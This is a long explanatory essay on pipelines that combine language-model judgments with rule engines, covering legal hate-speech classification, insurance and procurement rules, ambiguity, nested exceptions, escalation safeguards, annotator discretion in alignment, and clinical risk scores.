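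Von Cossel calls this a contested boundary case. The leaves about the attack itself (H and V) can also be difficult, because they can require the reader to weigh public peace and human dignity against the speaker's constitutional right to free expression. A court might spend several pages on that question, but the pipeline's answer is a single yes or no, even if the model produces some reasoning first.

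### Six models on the same tree

Von Cossel tested the method on the Legal Hate Speech Dataset, which contains 1,000 German posts. Most came from court decisions, web searches and an older research collection, and the others were synthetic. Two paid lay annotators labelled 15 legal elements of each post, and a legal expert reviewed about a tenth of the posts. A fixed formula then turned the element labels into a final label, punishable or not.

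Six models, all now old, worked through a slightly more detailed version of the tree. Each also judged the posts under two ordinary prompts. The long prompt contained the statute, definitions of its elements, an explanation of how they fit together and an instruction to reason step by step. It gave the model much the same law as the tree did, but the model's verdict did not have to agree with its intermediate answers. The short prompt contained only the question of whether the post was punishable under section 130(1).

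Most of the posts were lawful, so accuracy alone says little, and von Cossel relied mainly on two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are punishable:

precision = correct flags / (correct flags + false alarms)

Recall is the share of punishable posts that the system flags:

recall = correct flags / (correct flags + missed posts)

A system that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision. One that flags a single obvious case has perfect precision and very low recall. The main results were:

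| Model | Tree: precision | Tree: recall | Long prompt: precision | Long prompt: recall | Short prompt: precision | Short prompt: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
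| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

The tree roughly doubled precision for the first three models, and recall stayed above 0.8. Judging from the published scores, 75 to 80 of the posts in this test were punishable. GPT-4o with the long prompt therefore caught nearly all of them but raised about 150 false alarms. With the tree, it missed about a dozen and raised about 13 false alarms. The long prompt had no consistent advantage over the short one, so most of the improvement seems to come from making the model judge each condition separately and computing the verdict from its answers.

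Von Cossel attributes the false alarms to what he calls scope drift, in which a model treats offensive speech as if it were illegal. For example, most of the prompted models flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes when a post only mentioned it. The task was limited to subsection (1), and a different subsection covers Holocaust denial. The tree makes the model check the post against each condition of the right provision.

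The last three rows of the table matter more for accountability. All six models used the same tree and guidance, and every verdict came with an equally clear derivation, yet precision ranged from 0.48 to 0.86 and recall from 0.14 to 0.91. About half of DeepSeek V3's flags were false alarms. With the tree, GPT-5 mini found only around 11 of the punishable posts, although it had found nearly all of them under the ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was still 0.92 because it rarely flagged anything and so was right about most lawful posts.

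Part of the explanation is arithmetic. To find a punishable post, a model must recognise every condition that the formula joins with "and". If it recognises each of three required conditions in 90% of the punishable posts, and its mistakes are independent, it will find 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, of them. At 50% for each condition, it would find about one in eight, which is close to GPT-5 mini's result. Alternatives joined by "or" have the opposite effect, because one mistaken yes makes that part of the formula true. A rule engine can therefore magnify a model's slight tendency to answer yes or no into a large difference in outcomes. The study compares only final verdicts, so it does not show which conditions GPT-5 mini rejected.

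Von Cossel acknowledges that the structure cannot fully override a model's tendency to flag too much or too little. He also writes that the architecture moves bias from the model's inference to the design of the tree and the choice of guidance, rather than removing it. The spread between the models suggests that much of the bias stays in the inference.

The main test covers only 868 posts, because von Cossel excluded the 132 on which the two lay annotators disagreed about the label. These are probably the posts that most resemble Hart's penumbra, so the headline figures describe the clearer cases. The reference labels also came from a formula applied to separate elements, which may favour a method that divides the question similarly.

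A second test used 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, only nine of them punishable. GPT-4o and Mistral Large each found eight of the nine, but GPT-4o raised five false alarms and Mistral Large seven, so their precision fell to 0.62 and 0.53 respectively. Von Cossel thinks this set contains more borderline cases because it includes posts on which the lay annotators disagreed. The tree still did much better than the long prompt, which led GPT-4o to raise 22 false alarms. But with only nine positives, one missed post changes recall by 11 percentage points. GPT-5 mini flagged one post, wrongly, and its accuracy was 90%, slightly lower than if it had flagged nothing.

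Von Cossel is also affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, which shares its name with the method, and the experiments used a proprietary commercial implementation. The classification outputs are public, but other researchers have to get the posts from the dataset's creators. Current models may agree more closely about this statute, but a new model would still need its own test, because a tree that works well with one model can fail badly with another.

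The procurement pipeline supports the same conclusion on a smaller scale. Haufe and Stolzenburg compared two ways for a model to judge the conditions. In one, the model rated each condition on a three-level scale, then reconsidered its confidence in each rating. In the other, it gave repeated yes-or-no answers about separate passages, and software combined them. The best version of the first method reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.874, compared with 0.782 for the second. Changing only the logic that combined the conditions moved the score by about one to six points.

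These figures come from 200 documents that one author labelled, and results varied fairly widely between test runs. A version that learned the conditions directly from the text, without a language model, scored highest at 0.899. The language model adds condition values that a person can check against particular passages.

### Unclear answers and missing facts

Suppose the clinic's letter left out when the traveller's symptoms began. The model could not tell whether the illness was sudden, and a field that accepts only true or false cannot record that uncertainty. The usual solution is to record false. The engine would refuse the claim, and the log would be the same as if the letter had described a year of symptoms.

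In computer science, the closed-world assumption is that anything missing from the record is false. It works well when the record is complete. If a railway timetable lists no train at 14:10, there is no train at 14:10. The assumption also works for some conditions in the procurement pipeline, such as whether a document contains an offer number, provided the model has seen the whole text. A clinic letter is only partial evidence about an illness, because the doctor may have had no reason to record when the pain started.

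The VA tool shows that the assumption can fail badly. In its first step, the model extracted basic details from each contract and wrote "not found" where it could not find them. For one contract, it labelled every field "not found" and still classified the contract as munchable. Its explanation was that it had reached this result "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support" and had assumed the contract covered administrative or similar services. The model therefore treated missing evidence for a condition as showing that the condition was not met, then made a guess about the services that counted against the contract.

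The contract paid for maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to reposition patients. The prompt listed maintenance of critical medical equipment among the services to keep, so its rules might well have protected this contract if the model had identified the contract's purpose. The criteria ProPublica published allowed the answer "N/A" for contract modifications but had no equivalent answer for a contract that the model could not identify.

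Lavingia said that VA employees reviewed the list of flagged contracts before anyone terminated anything, and the department described several rounds of review. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the department's watchdog found that the contract reviews were quick and had strict deadlines, but generally complied with the requirements for termination.

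Whether false is the safer default depends on how the designers worded the condition. The travel policy covers an illness if it "was sudden", so treating an unknown as false leads to a refusal. If the policy instead covered every illness except one that "began before the trip", the same default would lead to payment. Lawyers would call this a question of burden of proof, meaning who should lose when there isn't enough evidence. Legislatures and courts usually settle that question openly, but a programmer building a pipeline can settle it without noticing, by phrasing a condition positively or negatively.

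The alternative is to leave the value open and let the engine calculate with three values:

- true and unknown = unknown
- false and unknown = false
- true or unknown = true
- false or unknown = unknown

The travel rule requires A and B and (C or D). If the policy covered the trip (A) and the traveller either gave prompt notice (C) or had a good excuse for the delay (D), the outcome depends on B, so somebody has to ask the clinic when B is unknown. If A is false, the claim fails whatever the clinic says, so nobody needs to ask. If D is true, it doesn't matter whether the notice was prompt. An unknown value therefore holds up a case only when the outcome depends on it, so leaving values open creates less extra work than designers might fear.

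This approach will make some claimants wait longer, and an insurer that never resolves its open cases has in effect refused them. The approach also works only if the model detects that information is missing. In the ceiling-lift case the model did detect this, but the second step did not use that finding.

A middle category can also mix up different problems. The three-level scale in the procurement pipeline runs from "not fulfilled" to "clearly fulfilled", with "partially fulfilled or uncertain" in between. That middle category can include both an offer valid "while stocks last", which arguably specifies its period of validity in part, and an offer whose scan is too blurred to read, which needs a better scan. The pipeline converts the ratings into numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps separate values for clear and vague evidence, which preserves some of the distinction. Finally, it compares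 a combined score with a threshold and returns valid or not valid.

Von Cossel suggests replacing the yes-or-no leaves with calibrated probabilities or votes from several models. Either would show that an answer was doubtful, but a score of 0.6 for "sudden" doesn't show whether the doubt is about the medical facts or the meaning of the word. Checking the model's quotations and allowing it to abstain can help when facts are missing, but no further document will settle what the word means.

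### Rival readings behind a single answer

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) examines what people lose when a model settles the meaning of an ambiguous term for them. It defines ambiguity collapse as what happens when a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the ways people normally discuss, dispute and justify meanings.

They distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, although their argument covers both. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings. For example, "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with unclear limits. "Sudden" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean "abrupt", which fits the night of severe pain, or "unexpected", which fits less well after ten days of discomfort. Even if the insurer chose "abrupt", it would still have to decide how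 quickly an illness must develop to qualify.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe how a model's yes-or-no answer hides other possible readings of a condition. A claims handler who sees "B: true" does not learn that another reading would have produced "false". They also describe how the answer hides which cases were borderline. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen library books under a law against depictions of "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a classic borderline case under such a rule. Once a model has answered yes or no, the Bible looks just like the clear cases that received the same answer.

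Automated systems can obscure difficult judgments even without a language model. The US tax authority's automated Interactive Tax Assistant, for example, asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". According to research on the service, a person with an unusual case may rely on its answer and later learn that the courts disagree about the deduction, or that it was never available. The taxpayer at least answers the question and may notice that it is difficult, whereas in a hybrid pipeline the model answers it and the person affected may never see it.

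A choice between values can also look like a finding of fact, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call normative smuggling. In the "German potatoes" post, for example, a "no" for public peace depends on a view about whether a majority can be a victim in the relevant sense. Von Cossel states and defends that view, but a log would normally record only the "no".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also disagree with He and colleagues about what to do when models interpret a principle differently. When several models applied Anthropic's written principles for its AI systems, their answers about what would benefit humanity differed in 85% of scenarios. He and colleagues proposed clearer rules and instructions to make the interpretations more uniform. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that such differences can indicate that the principle leaves a real choice open, and that uniform answers would only hide that choice.

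This argument is conceptual, and its examples do not show how often the harms occur. One obvious objection is that the insurer must either pay or refuse, and that courts and officials settle doubtful meanings every day. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful, but they think institutions are different because they usually have identifiable decision-makers, recognised procedures and ways to contest the result. A model's answer usually comes without these safeguards, and people often treat it as final.

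Consistency also matters to claimants, since two travellers with the same symptoms should get the same result. The objection is therefore weaker if the insurer has considered both meanings of "sudden", chosen one and published it, because the model is then applying the insurer's decision, at least in the cases the decision covers. The objection is stronger if the model supplied the meaning itself and nobody at the insurer knew there was a choice.

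Using more than one human reader can reveal this problem, though it does not automatically solve it. The two annotators in the hate-speech dataset disagreed about 132 of the 1,000 posts, and anyone who compares their labels can find those posts and review them. A single model forced to label each post yes or no would have produced 1,000 answers with no sign of which ones a second reader might have disputed.

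## How a rule, an exception or a priority is selected

The model chose the rule "Medical expenses abroad, version 3", which is recorded in one entry of the travel log, and the later entries concern only that rule's four conditions. A real travel policy has many more clauses, and someone has to work out which ones matter to a claim before an engine can apply any of them. Medicine has a similar problem because a clinical decision rule is valid only for certain kinds of patient.

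Suppose the gallbladder claimant's policy also contains these clauses:

- Exclusion 7: the insurer does not pay for an illness whose symptoms began before departure.
- Exclusion 7 does not apply if the symptoms were too mild for a reasonable person to see a doctor.
- Clause 12: the insurer pays for emergency surgery abroad in all cases.

The discomfort began before the traveller left home, so Exclusion 7 defeats the claim. If the discomfort was too mild to send a reasonable person to a doctor, the exception to the exclusion restores the claim. If it was serious enough to do so, Exclusion 7 and Clause 12 contradict each other, and the outcome depends on which takes priority.

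The log would look the same if the model had checked Exclusion 7 and judged the discomfort mild, if it had given Clause 12 priority, or if it had never retrieved either clause. Replaying the rule that fired confirms the payment in all three cases. A reviewer who knows the policy well might ask about Exclusion 7, but nothing in the log would prompt them to. A pipeline can avoid this by running every rule on every case and recording a value for each clause, as PolicyGuard does. The workload grows with the rulebook, because the model has to judge every condition of every clause.

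### Rules the model overlooks

In *RuleWeaver*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models miss a rule they need. They took simple if-then statements from government reports, how-to guides, contracts and book summaries, and added qualifications, exceptions and priorities over several rounds. They then wrote 96 scenarios that each require five of these rules. Eleven models received a scenario, a question and a pool of 200 rules, and had to cite the rules they used.

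When the five necessary rules came from the same kind of source, the models cited 48% to 73% of them. When they came from different kinds, the range fell to 40% to 63%. Overall, 72% of answers left out at least one necessary rule. The number of rules provided made a large difference to some models. MiniMax-M2.7 cited 84.8% of the necessary rules when it received only those five, and 58.5% when it had to find them among 200.

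About two thirds of the answers that cited all five rules still misapplied at least one. Models applied rules with exceptions correctly only 35% of the time, the lowest rate of any type, though no type got above 43%. Answers to questions about which rule takes priority had the lowest average quality score, 28 out of 100.

Yu and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning modes where possible, so a current model that reasons at length would probably do better. But they could count the omissions only because they knew in advance which five rules each scenario required, and an insurer has no such list for a new claim.

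### Exceptions to exceptions

A model can also have every relevant rule in front of it and combine them wrongly. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gave models the full text of a set of rules and a structured description of a case, and asked whether the applicant qualified. One set is an invented law on spacecraft crews. Applicants need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C). Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission (D). An applicant therefore meets the requirement if this formula is true:

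A or (B and not C) or D

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence fails A and B but qualifies through D. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 correctly accepted the applicant every time. Simpson and colleagues identify two patterns in such mistakes. In *exemption anchoring*, the model counts failure on the ordinary route against an exemption that is sufficient on its own. In *exception chain collapse*, it gets the nesting wrong, for instance by making the exemption for experienced pilots depend on age.

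The full benchmark has 225 scenarios in four subject areas. The share of wrong answers in March was:

| Rules | Depth of exceptions | Scenarios | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK citizenship: knowledge of life in the UK | One level | 56 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| UK citizenship: English language | Two levels | 43 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Spacecraft crew | Three levels | 68 | 10.3% | 8.8% | 0% | 25.0% |
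| Construction insurance | Five levels | 58 | Not tested | Not tested | 3.4% | Not tested |

Errors increase with depth, but each depth comes from a different rule set, so differences in subject and drafting may explain some of the increase. The two deepest sets are synthetic. Simpson and colleagues also added 20 of the spacecraft scenarios after seeing where models failed.

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven spacecraft scenarios wrong. When the researchers ran each of those ten times, all 70 answers were wrong, so repeating the question would not have exposed the problem. A prompt that told the model to check each exemption independently cut wrongful rejections from seven to four but raised wrongful approvals from zero to 20.

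In April, the researchers repeated the tests with the same prompt and the same model names. Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on the spacecraft rules had dropped to 1.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had risen to 11.8%. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on an enlarged set of insurance scenarios. Nobody had announced a change to the models. Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. GPT-5.4 answered all of them correctly at a low reasoning setting, while Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at its default setting each missed one or two.

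Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the April results suggest that the strongest models no longer reliably fail on rules with three or five levels of exceptions. The change between March and April arguably matters more for an audit trail. An insurer that tested its model in March could have been running one that behaved differently by April, with the same model name in every log entry.

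### What compiling the rules settles

Simpson and colleagues propose that a language model translate the rules into formal logic once, before any case arrives, and that a solver then apply them. All three authors work for Aethis, which develops this system and is trying it out on UK immigration cases, where solicitors still make the decisions. They have published their scenarios and results so that others can check them.

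The solver answered all 225 scenarios correctly, but the formal rules it ran also defined the correct answers. The test shows that a solver applies an exception once the exception is in the formula. It doesn't show that a language model can write the formula, because no language model wrote the rules.

A second test, on nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems, did include that step. A model wrote the rules from the published task descriptions, and a model also read each case and supplied the condition values. The combined system got 94.8% of 949 cases right. On hearsay it answered 45 of 47 correctly, compared with 35 to 40 for three models that answered directly, but the researchers had refined their guidance for that task while looking at the test cases. On six tasks picked at random, the system's lead over the two Claude models was small and not statistically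 significant. Its much larger lead over GPT-5.4 came mostly from a prompt format that biased GPT-5.4 towards answering yes.

Compiling source text into rules helps most when a rule has several parts, but it still leaves a good deal to judgment. Simpson and colleagues say their guarantee covers only the execution of the rules, not whether the system found all the relevant source text or translated it faithfully. They rely on test cases written by experts to catch mistakes, and no independent lawyer has reviewed the generated rules. If the model left out Exclusion 7 when it compiled the travel policy, the engine would not apply it to any claim, and replaying the log would reproduce every decision without revealing the omission.

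Still, that would be one omission in a document that a lawyer can read, rather than thousands of omissions in individual cases. Simpson and colleagues describe this as moving the uncertainty from the decision to the specification. This is an advantage if somebody checks the specification against the policy.

*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the translation step. It calls applying a general rule while dropping an exception nested inside it *silent scope omission*. The benchmark contains 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, American tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies. Models had to turn each provision into a tree whose branches point to the exact words of the source. Performance fell sharply when exceptions had exceptions of their own, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the text. The models were good at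 finding the relevant words but often attached them to the wrong rule.

In the tree format, an exception must appear both as a condition of its own branch and as an exclusion in the general rule, so software can flag a general rule that lacks the exclusion. If two exceptions overlap and lead to different results, Chen and colleagues allow the tree to rank them only where the text contains an explicit cue. Otherwise, the tree carries an "Ambiguous" flag. Exclusion 7 and Clause 12 would probably need this flag, since neither mentions the other.

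Other systems write the ranking into the code. *LOGicalThought* (2025) instructs a language model to produce logical rules along with declarations such as "overrides(penguin_rule, bird_rule)", which gives the exception for penguins priority over the general rule about birds. A similar line ranking Exclusion 7 above Clause 12 would be more contentious because it would decide who pays for the surgery, yet it would look like a technical detail. Someone who read "refused under Exclusion 7" in the log could not tell from that entry that a model had written the ranking.

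### A missed escalation

Some pipelines let a model decide where a case goes next, for example to automatic approval or to a human reviewer. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested this on account setup for new staff at a contact-centre company. For each of 166 staff profiles, a model chose standard checks, enhanced checks or mandatory human approval. Company policy required human approval for anyone with high data access who was also a manager or a contractor, and 43 profiles met that condition.

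Qwen2.5, a small open model, sent none of the 43 profiles that needed human approval to a human. It chose enhanced checks for all of them, which was one level too low, even though its explanations mentioned the higher risk. Its accuracy on whether a case needed human approval was still 74%, because the other 123 profiles did not need it. This kind of mistake causes no error message. The new manager gets an account, and the missing approval may not be noticed until an audit. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, sent all 43 to a human, along with ten people who did not need approval.

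Neither model had access to the company's policy, so the experiment shows what the models chose from the case details and the names of the options. It provides little evidence of how well they follow a rule they can read. The profiles were synthetic, the two models are far weaker than current frontier systems, and one of the three researchers works for a subsidiary of the contact-centre company Teleperformance.

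As a safeguard, Pacella and colleagues have ordinary code calculate the minimum level of checking that the policy requires. If several policy rules apply, the strictest sets the minimum. The system then uses either that minimum or the model's proposal, whichever is stricter. With this safeguard, all 43 cases went to a human, as they had to by design. The safeguard never lowers a proposal, so Llama 3.1 still sent eight people for unnecessary approval. Pacella and colleagues accept that a simple rule could have made this decision without a model.

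Their log keeps the model's proposal beside the final route. In one run, Qwen2.5 proposed less checking than the policy required for 143 of the 166 profiles, including all 43 that needed human approval. An auditor could not see this from the final routes alone. Their method of resolving conflicts by choosing the stricter option is harder to copy. It works because everyone can agree that human approval is more cautious than enhanced checks. In the surgery claim, it doesn't settle which clause should take priority, because a wrongful refusal harms the traveller and a wrongful payment costs the insurer.

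### Principles without a ranking

Principles often conflict in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because developers often rely on broad ones such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" without ranking them. In a standard training method, annotators, who may be people or models, pick the better of two responses, and the system learns from their choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) drew on Hart and Dworkin in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* to study how much discretion these annotators have and how they use it.

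For each pair of responses, the researchers first determine which response each principle favours, if either. This gives three possible situations:

- *Consensus*: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- *Conflict*: at least one principle favours each response.
- *Indifference*: no principle favours either response.

In one real example, a user asks how to convince a friend to become an atheist. The first response invites the user to consider what belief in God might do for the friend, and the second asks how the user wants to persuade them. The first fits "balance both sides" and "avoid harm" better, while the second fits "be helpful" and "be obedient" better. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the first, and DeepSeek-V3 chose the second. Choosing either response puts one pair of principles above the other, although the annotator only had to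 name a response.

Buyl and colleagues say that consensus leaves no room for discretion. They define *discretion arbitrariness* as the share of consensus pairs in which an annotator who has a preference picks the response that the principles disfavour. They define the *supremacy* of one principle over another as the share of conflicts between them in which the annotator sides with the first. If an annotator sides with "avoid harm" in 80 of its 100 conflicts with "be helpful", the supremacy of "avoid harm" is 0.8.

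They then give each principle a priority weight, much as chess ratings summarise the results of many games. The weights are those that best predict the annotator's choices under this formula:

probability of siding with *c* over *d* = 1 / (1 + e^−(w_c − w_d))

Equal weights mean an even chance, and if *c*'s weight is higher by 1, it should win about 73% of the time. *Discretion discrepancy* compares the resulting rankings of two annotators. It is essentially the share of pairs of principles that they rank in opposite order, so 0% means identical rankings, 100% means reversed ones, and unrelated rankings would average about 50%.

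The researchers applied these measures to two public datasets of human choices, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2,354 test pairs about harmlessness) and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422). They used 21 principles from an earlier project on public input into AI rules, and GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured. Between 15% and 20% of pairs involved a conflict. The table also includes reward models, which learn to score responses as the human annotators would and are then used to train language models.

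| Annotator | Arbitrariness, HH-RLHF | Arbitrariness, PKU | Discrepancy with people, HH-RLHF | Discrepancy with people, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 8B reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, trained with a reward model | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B, trained with a reward model | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
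| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

The reward models reproduced the human ranking fairly well, but the language models trained with them did not. Llama-3's discrepancy on HH-RLHF was 69.0% before this training and 71.2% after. People working on HH-RLHF gave highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They put helpfulness, obedience and free speech near the bottom, which makes sense for a dataset about avoiding harm. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally ranked support for democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views highest.

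Changing the question can also reorder the principles about as much as replacing the human annotators with a model. The PKU annotators separately judged which response was more helpful and which was safer. The rankings behind those judgments differed from the ranking behind their general preference by 25.6% and 32.1%, and GPT-4o's ranking differed from it by about as much.

"Arbitrariness" is too strong for some of what the study measured. The annotators were not told to apply the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let them use their own intuitions about harm. A consensus can also mean that one principle favors a response and the other 20 favor neither. An annotator who chose the other response may have had a good reason that was not on the list, or may have interpreted a principle differently from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's near-perfect score mostly reflects agreement with itself, as Buyl and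 colleagues point out. The models are old, so the specific rankings may not hold for current ones.

These objections to the supremacy measure are weaker when the competing rules are written down and the reader has seen them. Suppose an insurer applied the measure to its own claims. If Exclusion 7 and Clause 12 both applied to 50 claims in a year and the pipeline refused 45 of them, the exclusion's supremacy would be 90%. The pipeline would usually be putting the exclusion above the clause, and nobody at the insurer may have approved that ranking. To calculate the figure, the insurer would need a log that recorded both clauses for every claim, including the one the pipeline overrode.

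## Clinical decision rules: judged items, thresholds and eligibility

Medicine has unusually good evidence about condition judgments, because researchers often ask several clinicians to apply the same rule to the same patients. A clinical decision rule is a short checklist or score that turns findings about a patient into a risk category or a recommendation, such as whether to order a scan. Software can do the arithmetic perfectly, but somebody has to judge some of the items and decide whether the rule suits the patient, and those steps are harder.

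### One judgment in the Wells score

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that has lodged in an artery of the lungs. It can kill, and its symptoms resemble those of many other illnesses. A CT scan with injected contrast dye will usually find it, but the scan exposes the patient to radiation and can damage the kidneys. The Wells score helps doctors decide who needs one. Zhang, Rameau and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria*, give its seven items:

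| Item | Points | Main basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a deep vein, such as a swollen leg | 3 | Examination |
| Embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis | 3 | The doctor's overall judgment |
| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 | Measurement |
| Immobile for three days, or surgery in the past four weeks | 1.5 | Medical history |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or the lungs | 1.5 | Medical history |
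| Coughing up blood | 1 | Patient's report |
| Active cancer | 1 | Medical history |

If the total is over 4, embolism counts as "likely" and the patient should go straight to the scan. At 4 or below, the doctor should first order a D-dimer, a blood test that can rule out a clot.

Suppose a breathless patient has a pulse of 110, which scores 1.5 points, and no other finding on the list. If the doctor thinks pneumonia is a better explanation, the total stays at 1.5 and the patient has the blood test first. If the doctor thinks embolism is at least as likely, that opinion adds 3 points, and the patient has the scan because the total of 4.5 is above the threshold of 4. A log of the second case would show correct arithmetic, but it would record the doctor's opinion in the same way as the pulse.

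The judged item determines the classification whenever the other six items add up to more than 1 and no more than 4. Saito, Tateishi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision-Making*, call it a notable limitation of the score because different doctors may answer it differently. They suggest that doctors widely adopted the score despite this because embolism is inherently hard to diagnose. The revised Geneva score, a rival, has no judged item.

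Zhang and colleagues wrote software to calculate the Wells score from hospital records and tested it on 202 emergency visits in New York that had led to a scan. The software could find a patient's pulse in the records but not the doctor's opinion, so it gave every patient the 3 points for that opinion, on the assumption that a doctor who had ordered the scan must have been seriously worried about embolism. Patients then needed more than 1 point from the other six items to pass the threshold, instead of more than 4. A fast pulse alone was enough, and the charts recorded one for 87 of the 202 patients.

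The software and two clinicians who reviewed the charts put 92.1% of the patients in the same risk group. But the reviewers also gave everyone the 3 points, so the comparison couldn't test the assumption. The assumption seems doubtful, because a doctor may order a scan to exclude an embolism that is less likely than pneumonia, and only 26 of the 202 patients had an embolism. It also makes the score partly circular, since the decision to scan adds 3 of the points that are then used to justify the scan.

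The software recognised every fast pulse, but it also missed signs of a leg clot in 13 of the 28 patients who had them. In 12 of those 13 cases, the signs were in the doctor's notes, and the software searched only the nurse's summary of the main complaint. Zhang and colleagues suggest that software should fill in the items it extracts reliably, show where each value came from, and leave the rest to the clinician.

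### One point in the HEART score

Emergency doctors use the HEART score to estimate how likely a patient with chest pain is to have a serious heart problem soon. The letters stand for history, ECG (the electrical trace of the heartbeat), age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that enters the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Each item gives 0, 1 or 2 points. For history, the doctor judges whether the patient's account is slightly, moderately or highly suspicious.

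REBEL EM's *The Real-World Calculation of the HEART Score*, a review on an emergency-medicine blog, gives the usual risk bands. Patients with 0 to 3 points have a 0.9–1.7% 30-day risk of death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen the heart's arteries, and doctors can consider sending them home. The risk is 12–16.6% with 4 to 6 points and 50–65% with 7 or more.

A 58-year-old smoker with a minor ECG abnormality and normal troponin has 3 points before the doctor scores the history. If the doctor rates the history slightly suspicious, the total stays at 3 and the patient can probably go home. If the doctor rates it moderately suspicious, the total is 4 and the patient stays for observation. The risk figure attached to the case rises about tenfold, although the patient's actual risk does not depend on how the doctor rated the history. The percentages are averages for everyone in a score band,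 and they look more precise than the judgment that placed this patient in it.

### How far clinicians agree

Two doctors who scored histories at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of answers that would match if each doctor kept the same mix of answers but assigned them to patients at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial". When answers have an order, weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

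Pawlukiewicz, Geringer and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater agreement of the HEART score history component*, had four doctors score the histories of 60 patients from the same written data. The senior emergency physician gave 0, 1 and 2 points to 26.7%, 38.3% and 35.0% of the patients. The senior internist gave them to 45.0%, 36.7% and 18.3%. Chance agreement was therefore

0.267 × 0.450 + 0.383 × 0.367 + 0.350 × 0.183 = 0.325

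They actually agreed on 55%, so kappa was (0.55 − 0.325) / (1 − 0.325), or 0.33.

All four doctors worked from the same extracted facts, so they differed over how suspicious those facts were, not over what the patient had said. This is closer to Hart's problem of classification than to Frank's problem of finding the facts. The senior emergency physician agreed much more closely with a trainee in the same specialty (kappa 0.70), so some of the difference may come from the habits of a specialty. With one doctor of each kind, the study can't separate those habits from personal ones.

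Other researchers have compared every item of the score. Niven, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Do all HEART Scores beat the same*, had two doctors and two nurses score each of 88 patients at a London hospital. Gershon, Yagapen and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-rater Reliability of the HEART Score*, had pairs of emergency physicians score 311 patients in Oregon. Wu, Yiadom and colleagues (2016), in *Documentation of HEART score discordance between emergency physician and cardiologist evaluations*, calculated scores from the notes that an emergency physician and a cardiologist each wrote about 33 patients in Nashville.

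| Item | London (intraclass correlation) | Oregon (weighted kappa) | Nashville (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| ECG | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Risk factors | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Age | 1 | Taken from the record | Always the same |
| Troponin | 1 | 0.83 | Always the same |
| Whole score | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

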